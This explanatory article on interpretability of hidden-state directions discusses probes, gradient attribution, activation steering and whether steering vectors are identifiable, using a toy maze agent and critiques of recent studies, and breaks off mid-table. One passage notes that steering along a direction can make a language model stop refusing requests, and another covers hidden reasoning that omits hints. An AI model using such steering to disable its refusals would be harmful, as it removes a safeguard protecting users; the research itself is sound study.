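# When causal and gradient tests cannot tell hidden-state directions apart

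## Hidden states, directions and the tests applied to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, including how they implement memory. An agent that acts over many steps often needs information that it observed earlier and can no longer observe. It carries this information forward in a list of numbers called its hidden state. Researchers look for directions in the space of hidden states that represent something recognisable, such as a remembered signal or a plan, and test each candidate by measuring how the agent's output depends on it. When several different directions pass the same tests equally well, the tests do not show which one the agent uses, so researchers cannot conclude from them that they have located the memory.

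### The hidden state

A recurrent agent repeats one computation at every step. It combines the hidden state hₜ with a new observation oₜ, chooses an action aₜ, and passes an updated state on to the next step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, write this as

hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, oₜ),  aₜ = π(oₜ, hₜ).

Training sets the functions f and π, which then stay fixed, so anything the agent retains of its past must be in h. Li and colleagues trained such agents on partly visible grid mazes and did not reset the hidden state when an episode ended and the agent returned to the start. Since no parameters changed after training, any adaptation to a particular maze had to happen in the hidden state.

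Hidden states vary in size. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents with hidden states of 128 numbers on small memory tasks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its hidden state has 32 numbers for each square of an 8-by-8 board in each of three layers, or 6,144 in all.

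Agents built on language models have the same basic structure. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, describes a history state that the agent updates with each observation, and an action that depends on that state and the latest observation. But much of this history is text in the context window, the text the model is currently processing, which serves as working memory. As the model processes this text, it computes the vectors that researchers examine. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) as holding one vector for each token, or word fragment. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. In a language model, "the hidden state" means the vector at a chosen layer and token, and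 that choice is part of any claim about it.

A toy agent makes the definitions easier to check by hand. The agent receives a cue c at the entrance of a maze, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It then walks down a corridor of varying length, where the cue is no longer visible, to a junction where it should turn right if the cue was +1 and left if it was −1. Its hidden state at the junction has three numbers, h = (c, c, s). The first two are copies of the cue, and s counts steps and is independent of c. The agent computes an action score z = h₁, the first number, and turns right if z is positive and left if z is negative.

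### Directions and where they come from

A network sometimes stores a memory in a single number or channel of its hidden state. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels in the hidden state of a Sokoban network hold future moves. A high value at a given square means that a box there will move in that channel's direction. More often, a single number responds to several unrelated things, which Barez and colleagues give as the reason researchers turned to other units, above all directions.

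A direction is a unit vector u in the space of states. The dot product u·h measures how far a state h lies along it. Only the line matters, so u and −u count as the same direction. The search for directions is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a state is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by the current strength of one concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings but cite representations that it does not fit.

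Even when the hypothesis holds, a remembered variable has two directions, which can differ. The encoding direction is the one along which the state moves when the variable changes. The simplest estimate of it is the difference between two average states. For example, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) finds a direction for logical validity in a language model by subtracting the mean state over arguments that the model labels invalid from the mean over those that it labels valid. In the maze, the two averages differ by (2, 2, 0), so the encoding direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The readout direction is the direction of the output's gradient, along which a small change of the state changes the output most. For z = h₁, it is (1, 0, 0).

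The distinction is familiar from other fields. A paper on brain imaging, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates it with two measurements. One equals the target quantity minus some noise, and the other is that noise alone. Their sum predicts the target perfectly, so the best predictor gives them equal weight, even though the noise is unrelated to the target and only cancels the error in the first measurement. Covariance with the predicted value reveals this, because it is about zero for the noise. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use the same kind of covariance formula to estimate encoding directions in image-recognition networks. They pair each encoding direction with a separate decoding direction, which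 detects the concept in a given state.

A common way to find out whether a state contains some piece of information is a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to recorded states. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the usual form for a yes-or-no property,

p = sigmoid(w·h + b),

where fitting supplies the weights w and the constant b, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The direction of w then becomes a candidate. Probes can also measure how well a memory holds up. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), linear probes recover such things as the geometry of the destination and the distance to other aircraft from the memory of a drone-navigation agent, after someone else has briefly taken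 over the controls. The paper adds a warning. A probe may do worse after the interruption because the agent has lost the information, or because the same information now sits in the state in a different form.

A probe's weights are part of the researcher's classifier, and the network never uses them. A probe's success therefore does not guarantee that the information it detects plays any causal role in behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of interpretability methods, makes this point about all probes. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) probes language-model agents for signs that they are about to need something from memory, and explicitly limits its claims to prediction.

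Two further methods need no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the recorded states vary along them. Jeffrey Elman applied it to a simple recurrent network in 1991, and Li and colleagues used it to plot their maze agents' states, which settled into closed loops. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called atoms, so that each state is approximately a sum of just a few. The dictionary usually has more atoms than the state has dimensions. Neither method, in its standard form, uses the agent's output, so the directions they return still need testing.

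### Gradient attribution

One family of tests works from slopes. Let ∇z be the gradient of the output, the list of its slopes with respect to each number in the state, and let h⁰ be a baseline state, typically all zeros. The gradient attribution of a direction u is

(∇z·u) × (u·(h − h⁰)),

the output's slope along u times how far the state lies along u from the baseline. In the maze, the slope along (1, 0, 0) is 1 and the displacement from zero is c. The attribution is c, which is the whole of the action score.

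In a real network the slope varies from state to state, so the slope at one state may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change. Integrated gradients, a widely used refinement, instead uses the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the state. This version is attractive because, as *Causal Abstraction* explains, the scores of all the numbers in the state add up exactly to the difference in output between the state and the baseline. The maze agent's output is linear, so its slope is the same everywhere and the two versions give the same scores.

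### Interventions

The other family of tests changes the state during a run, continues the computation, and records how the output changes. Ablation removes the part of the state along a direction, or sets it to a constant such as its average. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the state. Interchange replaces the part along the direction with the corresponding part from another run. Whole-state patching replaces the entire state at a location with that of another run.

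Suppose the maze agent is at the junction with hidden state h = (1, 1, 5) and score 1, and that a run with the opposite cue gave h′ = (−1, −1, 8). For u = (1, 0, 0), the four operations give the following results.

| Operation | New state, in general | New state in the maze | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (u·h)u | (0, 1, 5) | 0 |
| Steering by −2u | h − 2u | (−1, 1, 5) | −1 |
| Interchange | h + (u·h′ − u·h)u | (−1, 1, 5) | −1 |
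| Whole-state patching | h′ | (−1, −1, 8) | −1 |

Researchers use these names loosely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "interchange intervention", "causal tracing" and "resample ablation" as other names for activation patching, a term for any replacement of a network's internal values. For directions, the important distinction is how much of the state the researcher replaces.

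Whole-state patching is a useful reference because it involves no learning and no choice of direction. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the vector at one layer and one token with one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the inserted vector carried enough of the difference between the two sentences to change the answer.

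A single hidden state often does not carry enough information to produce the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* took states from runs in which a model reasoned step by step and placed them, one at a time, into runs in which it answered directly. On average, only 17% of the states led Llama 3.1 8B to the answer, and 28% led Qwen 2.5 7B to it. If replacing the entire state succeeds in 17% of cases, an interchange along one direction that succeeds in 15% is a rather good result, even though it is far below 100%.

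### The random-direction control

A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a network, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence by itself. Researchers usually repeat the intervention along random directions, keeping its size and number of dimensions the same. A candidate direction has to do clearly better than these.

Bush and colleagues ran this comparison on their Sokoban agent. They fitted probes for the agent's future moves and future box pushes, then steered the agent by adding the probes' weight vectors to its memory at particular squares. Each test level had a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent took the longer solution. In the third layer, the vectors for the agent's route succeeded in 98.8% of cases, against 27.8% for random vectors of similar length. For the route of a box, the figures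 were 80.6% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the gap for boxes was much smaller, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

A random success rate near 30% is high for an intervention with no content, and only the control revealed it. The rate was also unstable for the agent's route, where the standard deviation over five sets of random vectors was more than 30 percentage points in every layer. A comparison with a single set could therefore have given almost any result.

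The control can also show that a direction found by a successful probe does no better than a random one when used for edits. Allchin trained agents to steer a hidden machine with a handful of states into a winning state. In one task, a probe could decode the machine's current state well even though the agents played badly. Allchin then edited the agents' memory along the decoded direction and counted how often their preferred action changed to the one the edit should produce. Over five training runs, the rate ranged from 4% to 47%, against 4% to 7% for random directions of equal length. In two of the five agents, edits along the decoded direction did no better than random ones. In seven other agents, also trained to predict the machine's state, the edits worked in 32% to 68% of cases, against 0% to 21% for random ones.

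Matching the number of dimensions also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 channels of their Sokoban network as carrying plans and 37 as not. Erasing the long-term content of the 59 lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Some of that gap might come simply from erasing more channels, so they also erased a random 37 of the 59, and the drop was still 41.3%.

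Random directions are easy to beat, though. In 128 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has an overlap of only about 0.09 with any given direction (1 would mean they coincide), so it has little in common with whatever the network uses. A candidate that beats it is related to the output, but another direction chosen with equal care might have done just as well.

### Identifiability, and four candidates for one memory

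Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely, apart from harmless differences such as sign or scale. Suppose someone wants to know how rents depend on floor area and on the number of rooms, but every flat in the records has exactly one room per 20 square metres. If a rent of 15 euros per square metre fits the records perfectly, so does 300 euros per room, or 10 euros per square metre plus 100 per room. No number of additional flats with the same proportions would show which is right. The rent of a flat with those proportions is identifiable from the records, but the separate effects of area and rooms are not, unless the records also include a few flats with unusually small rooms.

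Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this vocabulary to neural networks. They call a set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class, and their example is much like the flats. If sentiment and topic always change together in the texts a researcher collects, a method that learns from those changes will not recover either one separately. Barez and colleagues give a similar caveat about directions that have passed a causal test. Steering along one direction can make a language model refuse requests or stop refusing them, but this does not show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

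The maze agent has the same problem in miniature. Its first two numbers are always equal, so a probe can recover the cue without error from the first, from the second, or from any weighted combination in which the two weights add up to 1. Recorded states cannot decide between these probes. Interventions offer some hope, because a researcher can set the two numbers to different values even though the agent never does. There are four directions to consider:

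- a = (1, 0, 0) is the readout direction. The action score at the junction depends on this number and no other.
- b = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the encoding direction. When the cue changes and the step count stays the same, the state moves along this line.
- n = (0, 1, 0) holds a perfect copy of the cue, which the agent does not read at this step.
- k = (0, 0, 1) is the step counter. It carries no information about the cue, and a sound test ought to reject it.

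Each of a, b and n has some claim to be called the agent's memory of the cue. Which of them is it?

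## When two directions count as equivalent under a test

Whether two directions in the maze agent count as equivalent depends on the test. Suppose a researcher steers the agent at the junction and records only the action score. As before, steering by −2a from h = (1, 1, 5) gives a score of −1. Adding −2(a + 5n), which is (−2, −10, 0), gives the state (−1, −9, 5) and the same score, even though most of this vector lies along the unread copy of the cue. Repeating the test in other corridors will not distinguish the two directions, because the score never depends on that copy.

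### A definition with four choices

Two directions are equivalent under a test if they give the same result in every run of it. A claim of equivalence therefore means little until someone has said which intervention to apply, on which inputs, which output to measure, and how large a difference to ignore. Write I(h, u) for the state that results from intervening on h along u, F for the measured output, and ε for the tolerance. Then u and w are equivalent if

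|F(I(h, u)) − F(I(h, w))| ≤ ε

for every state h that the chosen inputs produce.

Whether two directions count as equivalent can depend on details of the intervention as minor as vector length. The vector a + 5n is about 5.1 units long. If the researcher first scales every vector to length 1 and then adds −2 times the result, a still changes the score from 1 to −1, but a + 5n lowers it only to 0.61. The two vectors have equal effects again if the researcher may choose a different strength for each. Interchange with the opposite-cue run also distinguishes them, giving a score of −1 along a and 0.54 along a + 5n.

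When the tolerance ε is 0, equivalence sorts directions into separate classes, but with a larger ε it may not. For example, if u, v and w produce scores of 0, 0.08 and 0.16 and ε is 0.1, then u is equivalent to v and v is equivalent to w, but u is not equivalent to w. Researchers testing language models usually loosen the requirement further by comparing average scores instead of individual runs, so two vectors can count as equivalent even if they change different answers.

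### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain ties like the one in the maze with a short piece of linear algebra. The Jacobian J is the table of slopes of the output, with one row for each measured output and one column for each number in the state. For a small steering strength α,

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + αJv,

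with an error that grows as α². Now take any vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, steering by v + v₀ changes the output exactly as much as steering by v, up to that error. The vectors v₀ with this property make up the null space. If the state has d numbers and J has r independent rows (its rank), the null space has d − r dimensions, and everything of the form v + v₀ belongs to one class.

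In the maze, J is the single row (1, 0, 0), so its null space is the plane spanned by n and k. The class of a consists of all vectors (1, β, γ), for any numbers β and γ. This includes (1, 1, 0), which points along the encoding direction b. The vectors n and k are not in the class because steering along either does not change the score. So this test rules out the step counter and the unread copy of the cue, but it cannot distinguish the readout direction from the encoding direction.

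The shortest vector in the class is the gradient, a, which anyone with access to the network can compute. Recorded states determine the encoding direction just as firmly, so a researcher can identify either direction after specifying which one they want. However, the effect of steering along a vector does not establish that the agent stores the cue along that vector.

Members of one class can be perpendicular, as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are, though both raise the maze agent's score by 1. Larger sets of mutually perpendicular vectors with the same effect generally need longer vectors, because the squares of the overlaps between their unit vectors and the readout direction add up to at most 1. If a hundred unit vectors overlap with it equally, each overlap is at most 0.1, and each vector has to be at least ten times as long as the gradient vector to have the same effect. A report of many perpendicular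 steering vectors with the same effect is therefore hard to interpret without their lengths.

Measuring more outputs adds rows to J and can shrink the class of equivalent directions. If the maze agent also displayed its step count, J would have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The vector a + 5k would no longer be equivalent to a, because it would change the display. The vector a + 5n would still be equivalent to a, and only an output that depends on the second number, perhaps at a later step, could distinguish them.

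More inputs can also help, but only if the slopes vary between them, which they don't in the maze. If the agent instead used the first number in short corridors and the second in long ones, J would be (1, 0, 0) in short corridors and (0, 1, 0) in long ones, and a + 5n would tie with a only if the researcher tested just short corridors. In general, v₀ has to lie in the null space of every input's Jacobian. A test with one score for each of 100 prompts supplies at most 100 independent rows. In a state of 4,096 numbers, that leaves at least 3,996 dimensions of first-order ties on those prompts, for any network.

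The equivalence is only first-order, so it can fail when v₀ is long. Transformers rescale the state before each layer uses it. Suppose the maze agent also divided the state by its length before using the first number. Then steering by −2a would give a score of −0.19, while steering by −2(a + 5n) would give −0.10, because the large second number makes the state longer and the division then shrinks the first number more. The linear argument gives infinitely many equivalent vectors, but some are arbitrarily long, and those will not stay equivalent in a real network.

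### Weak tests and relabelled states

An exact tie of this kind will remain however many more runs the researcher does with the same intervention and output. Other ties occur only because the test was poor. Suppose the researcher records which way the agent turns, and tries to push it to the right on runs where the cue was +1. The agent turns right every time, whether the researcher pushes with a, n or k or doesn't push. The success rate is 100% in all four cases, but this is no evidence that the directions are equivalent. On runs where the cue was −1, adding 2a makes the agent turn right, while adding 2n or 2k has no effect. Small samples, noisy scores and vectors too weak to change anything also produce ties that are not evidence of equivalence.

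Venkatesh and Kurapath also make an argument that is separate from both kinds of tie. If we multiply every state by an invertible matrix A and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the outputs don't change, but a steering vector v becomes Av. In the maze, we could swap the first two numbers and have the agent read the second. Its readout direction would then be (0, 1, 0), the same list of numbers as n. They conclude that identifiability fails even when the weights are not held fixed.

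This matters when comparing two separately trained networks, but a researcher studying one network has its weights and can look up which number the score depends on. The vectors v and Av are the same answer written in two coordinate systems, so they are not competing explanations of the same network. The rest of this discussion keeps the network fixed.

### The steering experiment on two language models

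According to the paper's Proposition 1, for any steering vector there are infinitely many others, not multiples of it, that produce the same outputs in the linear approximation. The proposition assumes that the network is smooth almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out the trait in question, and that J has rank at least 1. The researcher can observe and change the state at one layer. The authors leave the exact nonlinear case to future work.

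Their experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose state has 2,048 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose state has 4,096. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of prompts. In one formality pair, the first prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance and the second asks for a text message to a friend about the same quarter. The steering vector v was the difference between the average states for the two sides of the pairs. They then drew a random vector v⊥ perpendicular to v and compared texts written under v with texts written under v + v⊥, ten for each of 100 new prompts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using a rule based on marker words, sentence length and style.

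The study measured the gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted a value below 0.2 as a tie. In the three-trait version, Cohen's d averaged 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama over ten random vectors. The study also tested steering by v⊥ alone and repeated the comparison in four prompt environments: standard prompts, new topics, new genres and safety-style prompts.

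| Model and trait | d between v and v + v⊥ | Effect of v⊥ alone, relative to v | d across the four environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 100.4% | 0.21 to 0.44 |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 100.6% | 0.22 to 0.52 |
| Qwen, humour | 0.072 | 100.5% | 0.24 to 0.51 |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 96.8% | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 100.4% | 0.27 to 0.63 |
| Llama, humour | 0.119 | 95.9% | 0.29 to 0.56 |

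A version with five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) reports similar ties, with a mean d of about 0.12 to 0.13 for added perpendicular vectors. It also compares two ways of finding a vector, the difference of averages and PCA. The resulting pairs had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, so they pointed in clearly different directions, and yet d stayed below 0.27. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.)

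Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret these results as evidence of large classes of equivalent vectors. The linear algebra is correct, but the argument extending it to language models has a gap, and the experiment supports that extension much less than the small values of d suggest.

### Does the Jacobian have a null space?

If the output is a single score, J has one row and the null space has d − 1 dimensions. In the paper, the output is all the logits, which are the model's scores for every possible next token. The appendix gives typical sizes of about 50,000 logits and 4,000 state dimensions. With 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, J can easily have rank 4,000, in which case Jv₀ = 0 only when v₀ = 0 and there are no exact ties. The stated assumptions allow this because they require only that the rank be at least 1.

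The proof avoids the problem by using effective rank, which counts only the directions that appreciably affect the output. The appendix suggests excluding those whose effect is less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. Effective rank is reasonable to measure, and it is probably well below d in most models. But the excluded directions can still affect the output slightly, so the argument then establishes only approximate ties. How close they are depends on the threshold and the length of v₀.

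The size of the null space is uncertain. The three-trait version leaves measuring it directly to future work. The appendix of the five-trait version gives ranks of 57 for Llama and 139 for Qwen, which would put 98.6% and 93.2% of the dimensions in the null space, but elsewhere it gives a range of 86% to 94%.

The paper's definition of equivalence requires the same output on every prompt, so v₀ has to lie in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. The main proof, however, treats J as one fixed matrix. The appendix addresses this by assuming that every prompt measures the same 139 dimensions in Qwen, in which case more data of the same kind would add no information about the rest. If the prompts measured unrelated dimensions instead, 15 of them would cover Qwen's 2,048, and 72 would cover Llama's 4,096 at a rank of 57 each. Real prompts presumably fall somewhere in between. Stacking the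 Jacobians of a few hundred varied prompts and computing the rank would show how far the equivalence classes shrink.

### How different are the two vectors?

The perturbed vector v + v⊥ contains all of v. Someone who believed that v was the only true formality direction would still expect the result Venkatesh and Kurapath found, because adding a little random noise to the right vector should leave it working. The comparison is therefore demanding only if v⊥ is large.

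The size of the added perpendicular vector, v⊥, is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. In the main procedure, the researchers draw v⊥ at length 1 and scale it so that the perturbed vector is about as long as v. By Pythagoras, adding a perpendicular vector always increases the length, so the two lengths can be close only if the addition is small. If they agree to within 1%, the addition is at most 14% of the length of v, and the cosine between the original and perturbed vectors is at least 0.99. Leaving v⊥ at length 1 raises the same problem, because the steering vector v is an unnormalised difference between two averages and may be much longer than 1. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector turns it by less than 6 degrees. In the paper's separate test on logits, v⊥ is as long as v, so adding it turns v by 45 degrees, which makes the comparison much fairer.

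That test measures the distance between the logits under v and under v + v⊥, and divides it by the distance between the logits under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. The ratio ran from 0.49 to 0.90, and the authors take values below 1 as support for their account. A little algebra shows that almost any vector would pass. Let p be the distance by which v moves the logits, and q the distance by which a typical random vector of that length moves them. In the linear approximation, adding v⊥ moves the logits by about q. The logits under v and under an unrelated random vector differ by about √(p² + q²), because the two movements are themselves unrelated and their squares add. The ratio is therefore about

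q / √(p² + q²),

which is below 1 for every v that has any effect. If v⊥ lay in the null space, the ratio would be 0. If v and a random vector moved the logits equally far, it would be 0.71, right in the middle of the reported range. For humour in Qwen, where the ratio was 0.90, the formula implies that v moved the logits only about half as far as a random vector did.

The same test compared the next tokens predicted under v and under v + v⊥, and the tokens matched in 81% to 96% of cases. This agreement is fairly close, but the two vectors are not equivalent for an output as fine-grained as the next token.

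### Did steering change anything?

The oddest numbers in the table are for v⊥ alone, where Venkatesh and Kurapath found that random vectors perpendicular to v achieved 96% to 101% of the effect of v. Vectors in the null space have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue in an appendix that a random perpendicular vector lies mostly in that space, and that the rest of it pushes the trait in no consistent direction. Steering with v⊥ alone should therefore leave the text near its unsteered score.

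The vector v fails the random-direction control on either reading of "effect". If "effect" means the score that the texts reached, the most likely explanation is that v did not raise it, and that the model scored about the same with no steering or with any other vector. If it means the gain over the unsteered model, then random vectors induce politeness and humour as effectively as vectors built to do so. That would be remarkable, but it would contradict the null-space account, in which random vectors do nothing.

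The paper attributes two of its results to ceiling effects, since many scores were already near the top of the scale. These results are that a few of the percentages exceed 100 and that scores for the same prompt under v and v + v⊥ were often almost uncorrelated. The explanation may well be right, but an experiment at the ceiling shows little about what a direction does, just as pushing the maze agent to the right shows little when it would have turned right anyway.

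The same doubt applies to the comparison with PCA in the five-trait version. A vector with a cosine of −0.54 to v has a sizeable component in the direction opposite to v. Both vectors could still have the same effect if most of v lies in the null space, but it seems more likely that neither had much effect.

The authors also varied the steering strength α for formality from 0 to 2 and found that the scores under v and v + v⊥ never differed by more than 0.023. The scores must be equal at α = 0, where nothing has been added, so this gap should be judged against how much both scores rise as α increases. A gap of 0.023 would be strong evidence that the two directions are equivalent under this test if the scores rose by 0.3, but not if they rose by only 0.02, because the gap would then be as large as the effect being studied.

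### When a small difference is evidence of equivalence

A noisy experiment can miss a real difference between two directions, so failing to find one does not show that they are equivalent. To argue for equivalence, a researcher chooses in advance the largest difference that would be harmless, then shows that the confidence interval for the actual difference lies entirely within that margin. A sensible margin here would be a fraction of the steering effect, such as a tenth of the gap between the steered and unsteered scores.

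Cohen's d divides the difference between two mean scores by the spread of the scores, so it doesn't show how much of the steering effect a perturbed vector keeps. Suppose unsteered texts average 0.88, texts steered with v average 0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.2. If a perturbed vector lost the whole effect, its texts would average 0.02 below those steered with v, and d would be 0.1. The paper's criterion would still count that vector as equivalent to v.

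The results across environments do not meet even that criterion. All 24 combinations of model, trait and environment have a d above 0.2, and seven have one above 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. The paper still calls the vectors largely equivalent. The standard prompts alone gave values from 0.22 to 0.44, several times those of the first experiment, although the comparison is nominally the same. The paper concludes that varied prompts do not remove the ambiguity, but one could equally conclude that v and v + v⊥ had begun to produce different effects.

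### Ties between vectors that work

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which steering had a clear effect. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. They then tried to steer the models into mentioning the hint in their written reasoning, using vectors built in four ways. Two were differences between average states, one computed from the model's own answers and the other from templates. They made the other two by gradient descent, adjusting a vector until the steered model was likely to produce a chosen text.

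On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all four vectors raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the hint by 0.24 to 0.28. The vector built from the model's own answers raised it from 0.62 to 0.89. Every vector had the same length, so differences in strength cannot explain the tie. The four also tied on the smaller Gemma-3 4B, but that tie is uninformative because none of them had much effect.

The vectors that tied did not all point in similar directions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two differences of averages had a cosine of 0.80 with each other in the 12B model, but their cosines with the optimised vectors were all at most 0.04 in absolute value. This may be a large-scale example of the gap between encoding and readout. Differences of averages capture how the hidden state changes when the behaviour changes, whereas gradient descent finds directions that change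 the output. The encoding and readout directions have a cosine of 0.71 in the maze and appear to be almost perpendicular in Gemma.

First, the cosines and the convincing effects come from different experiments. The cosines come from GPQA, where the first vector raised the rate by only 0.06, with a margin of error of 0.09. The convincing effects come from MMLU, where the researchers built new vectors and applied them at a different layer. Second, the tie is between average effects. On GPQA, the first vector made the model start mentioning the hint in 22% of cases and stop mentioning it in another 16%. A vector that made the model start in 6% of cases and stop in none would have the same net effect but change its behaviour very differently. Showing strict equivalence would require comparing the vectors question by question.

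Averages hide variation in other steering experiments too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and no type was clearly better than the others. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. With this much variation, the lack of a clear winner may only mean that the average is too coarse to rank the vectors.

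Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the individual differences averaged to form a vector point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this agreement by the average cosine between each difference and the final vector. Changing how the examples are paired can change this average but not the vector. Pairing the maze states (1, 1, 5) and (−1, −1, 8) gives the difference (2, 2, −3), whose cosine with the encoding direction is 0.69 because the step counts differ. If every pair had matching step counts, every cosine would be 1. When agreement is low even with careful pairing, there may be no single direction that the competing vectors estimate.

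### Assumptions that could break a tie

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a version of the Venkatesh and Kurapath study, lists four conditions under which a unique vector could be recovered: statistical independence, sparsity, validation in several environments and consistency across layers. But in a later version, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that varying the prompts alone did not help, and they leave methods based on independence and sparsity untested.

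In *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between pairs of a model's states rather than on the states themselves. The states in a pair may differ in several concepts at once, and the method doesn't need labels for which ones. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method recovers the separate concepts, and they report accurate steering in experiments with states from Llama-3.1.

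Here, the pattern of changes in the states distinguishes the equivalent directions. In the maze, these changes would single out the encoding direction and rule out a + 5n, because the agent's second number never changes five times as much as its first. A researcher still needs the output to tell whether the agent reads both copies of the cue or only one.

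## Why gradient attributions can tie

Gradient attribution depends on both where the state lies and what the output responds to, so it might be expected to distinguish the encoding direction from the readout direction. In the maze, it gives them exactly the same score. Write A(u) for the attribution of a direction u:

A(u) = (∇z·u) × (u·(h − h⁰)).

In this example, the agent is at the junction with c = +1 and h = (1, 1, 5), and the baseline h⁰ is all zeros. The gradient is (1, 0, 0), which gives the following scores.

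| Direction | Slope along it | Displacement along it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, the readout direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, the encoding direction | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Halfway between a and b | 0.92 | 1.31 | 1.21 |
| n, the unread copy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| k, the step counter | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The scores of n and k are 0, as they should be. But a and b tie at 1 although they are 45 degrees apart, because the larger displacement along b exactly offsets its lower slope. The direction halfway between them scores 1.21, which is higher than either of their scores and the action score itself.

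### The same tie in any network

Here g is the gradient and x is the state's displacement from the baseline, h − h⁰. Along the gradient direction, the slope is |g| and the component of x is g·x/|g|, so their product, the attribution, is g·x. Along the displacement direction, the slope is g·x/|x| and the component of x is |x|, which again gives g·x. The readout direction therefore always ties with the displacement direction. If the state and the baseline differ only in the variable of interest, the displacement direction is the encoding direction.

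The direction halfway between g and x has the highest attribution. If the angle φ between them is below 90 degrees, this direction scores (1 + cos φ)/(2 cos φ) times g·x. The factor is 1.21 for the 45 degrees between a and b, but it grows quickly as the angle widens. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured the angle in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the gradient of the log-probability of the correct next token. The absolute cosine between state and gradient averaged 0.033, compared with 0.018 for random vectors. At a cosine of 0.033, the halfway direction scores about 16 times as much as the whole state. Searching for the highest attribution therefore tends to select blends of what the state contains and what the output responds to, even if those blends don't correspond to anything the network computes.

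For any full set of perpendicular directions, the attributions add up to g·x, so one direction can score above this total if others have negative scores. In the plane of the maze agent's first two numbers, a and n score 1 and 0, while the halfway direction and its perpendicular score 1.21 and −0.21. Both pairs add up to 1, and the attributions are no reason to prefer one pair of axes to the other.

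### One output, one gradient

A single input and scalar output give one gradient. Every attribution follows from that gradient and the displacement, so a ranking of two million candidates still reflects only those two vectors. Requiring a particular score imposes one equation on the direction u, so in a state of 4,096 numbers, the directions that share any given score between the minimum and maximum form a 4,094-dimensional family.

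Testing more inputs does not separate a and b in the maze, because both score −1 when the cue is −1. In a real network, averaging over inputs makes an accidental tie between two candidates on a short list less likely. But each direction still gets only one number, and a large family of directions gets the same one.

More outputs supply more gradients, and Zeng and colleagues tried this on a small scale. The reconstructions from their sparse autoencoder missed part of each state. They split the missing part into a piece within the span of one, two or four gradients and a piece perpendicular to those gradients. The first gradient was that of the correct next token's log-probability, and the others were gradients of the scores of the model's most probable next tokens. They then added each piece back to the reconstruction and measured the cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the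 correct token a higher probability. The cross-entropy was 3.778 before they added either piece.

| Gradients used | Change from adding the piece inside their span | Change from adding the piece outside |
|---|---|---|
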